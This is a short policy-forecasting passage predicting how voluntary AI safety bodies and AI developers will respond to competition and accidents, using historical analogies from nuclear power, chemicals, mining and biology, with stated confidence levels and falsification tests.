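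A joint safety body without government backing will produce useful standards but will not stop a leading member from releasing a model. INPO had a regulator behind it, while Responsible Care expelled nobody for breaking its codes in its first decade. The 1974 pause shows that people sometimes obey their peers without any threat, but the scientists involved had much less money at stake than AI developers do. Confidence in this prediction is high. It would count against the prediction if even one voluntary body told one of its largest members to hold back a finished model and the company did so for a month or more without any official asking it to.

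After a serious accident that people survive, all the leading AI developers will become more careful for a time, mostly about the same kind of accident. Coal mines did so after disasters nearby, and TEPCO responded to a scandal over hidden faults with a fault-reporting system that did little to prepare it for a tsunami. Governments may also restrict the wrong work, as they did with some virus research. American nuclear reactors are the main exception, since their safety improved broadly and for decades. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because no AI accident has yet been large enough to test it. It would be evidence against this prediction if release schedules were unchanged six months after the accident, or if new precautions against unrelated dangers were still in force after five years.
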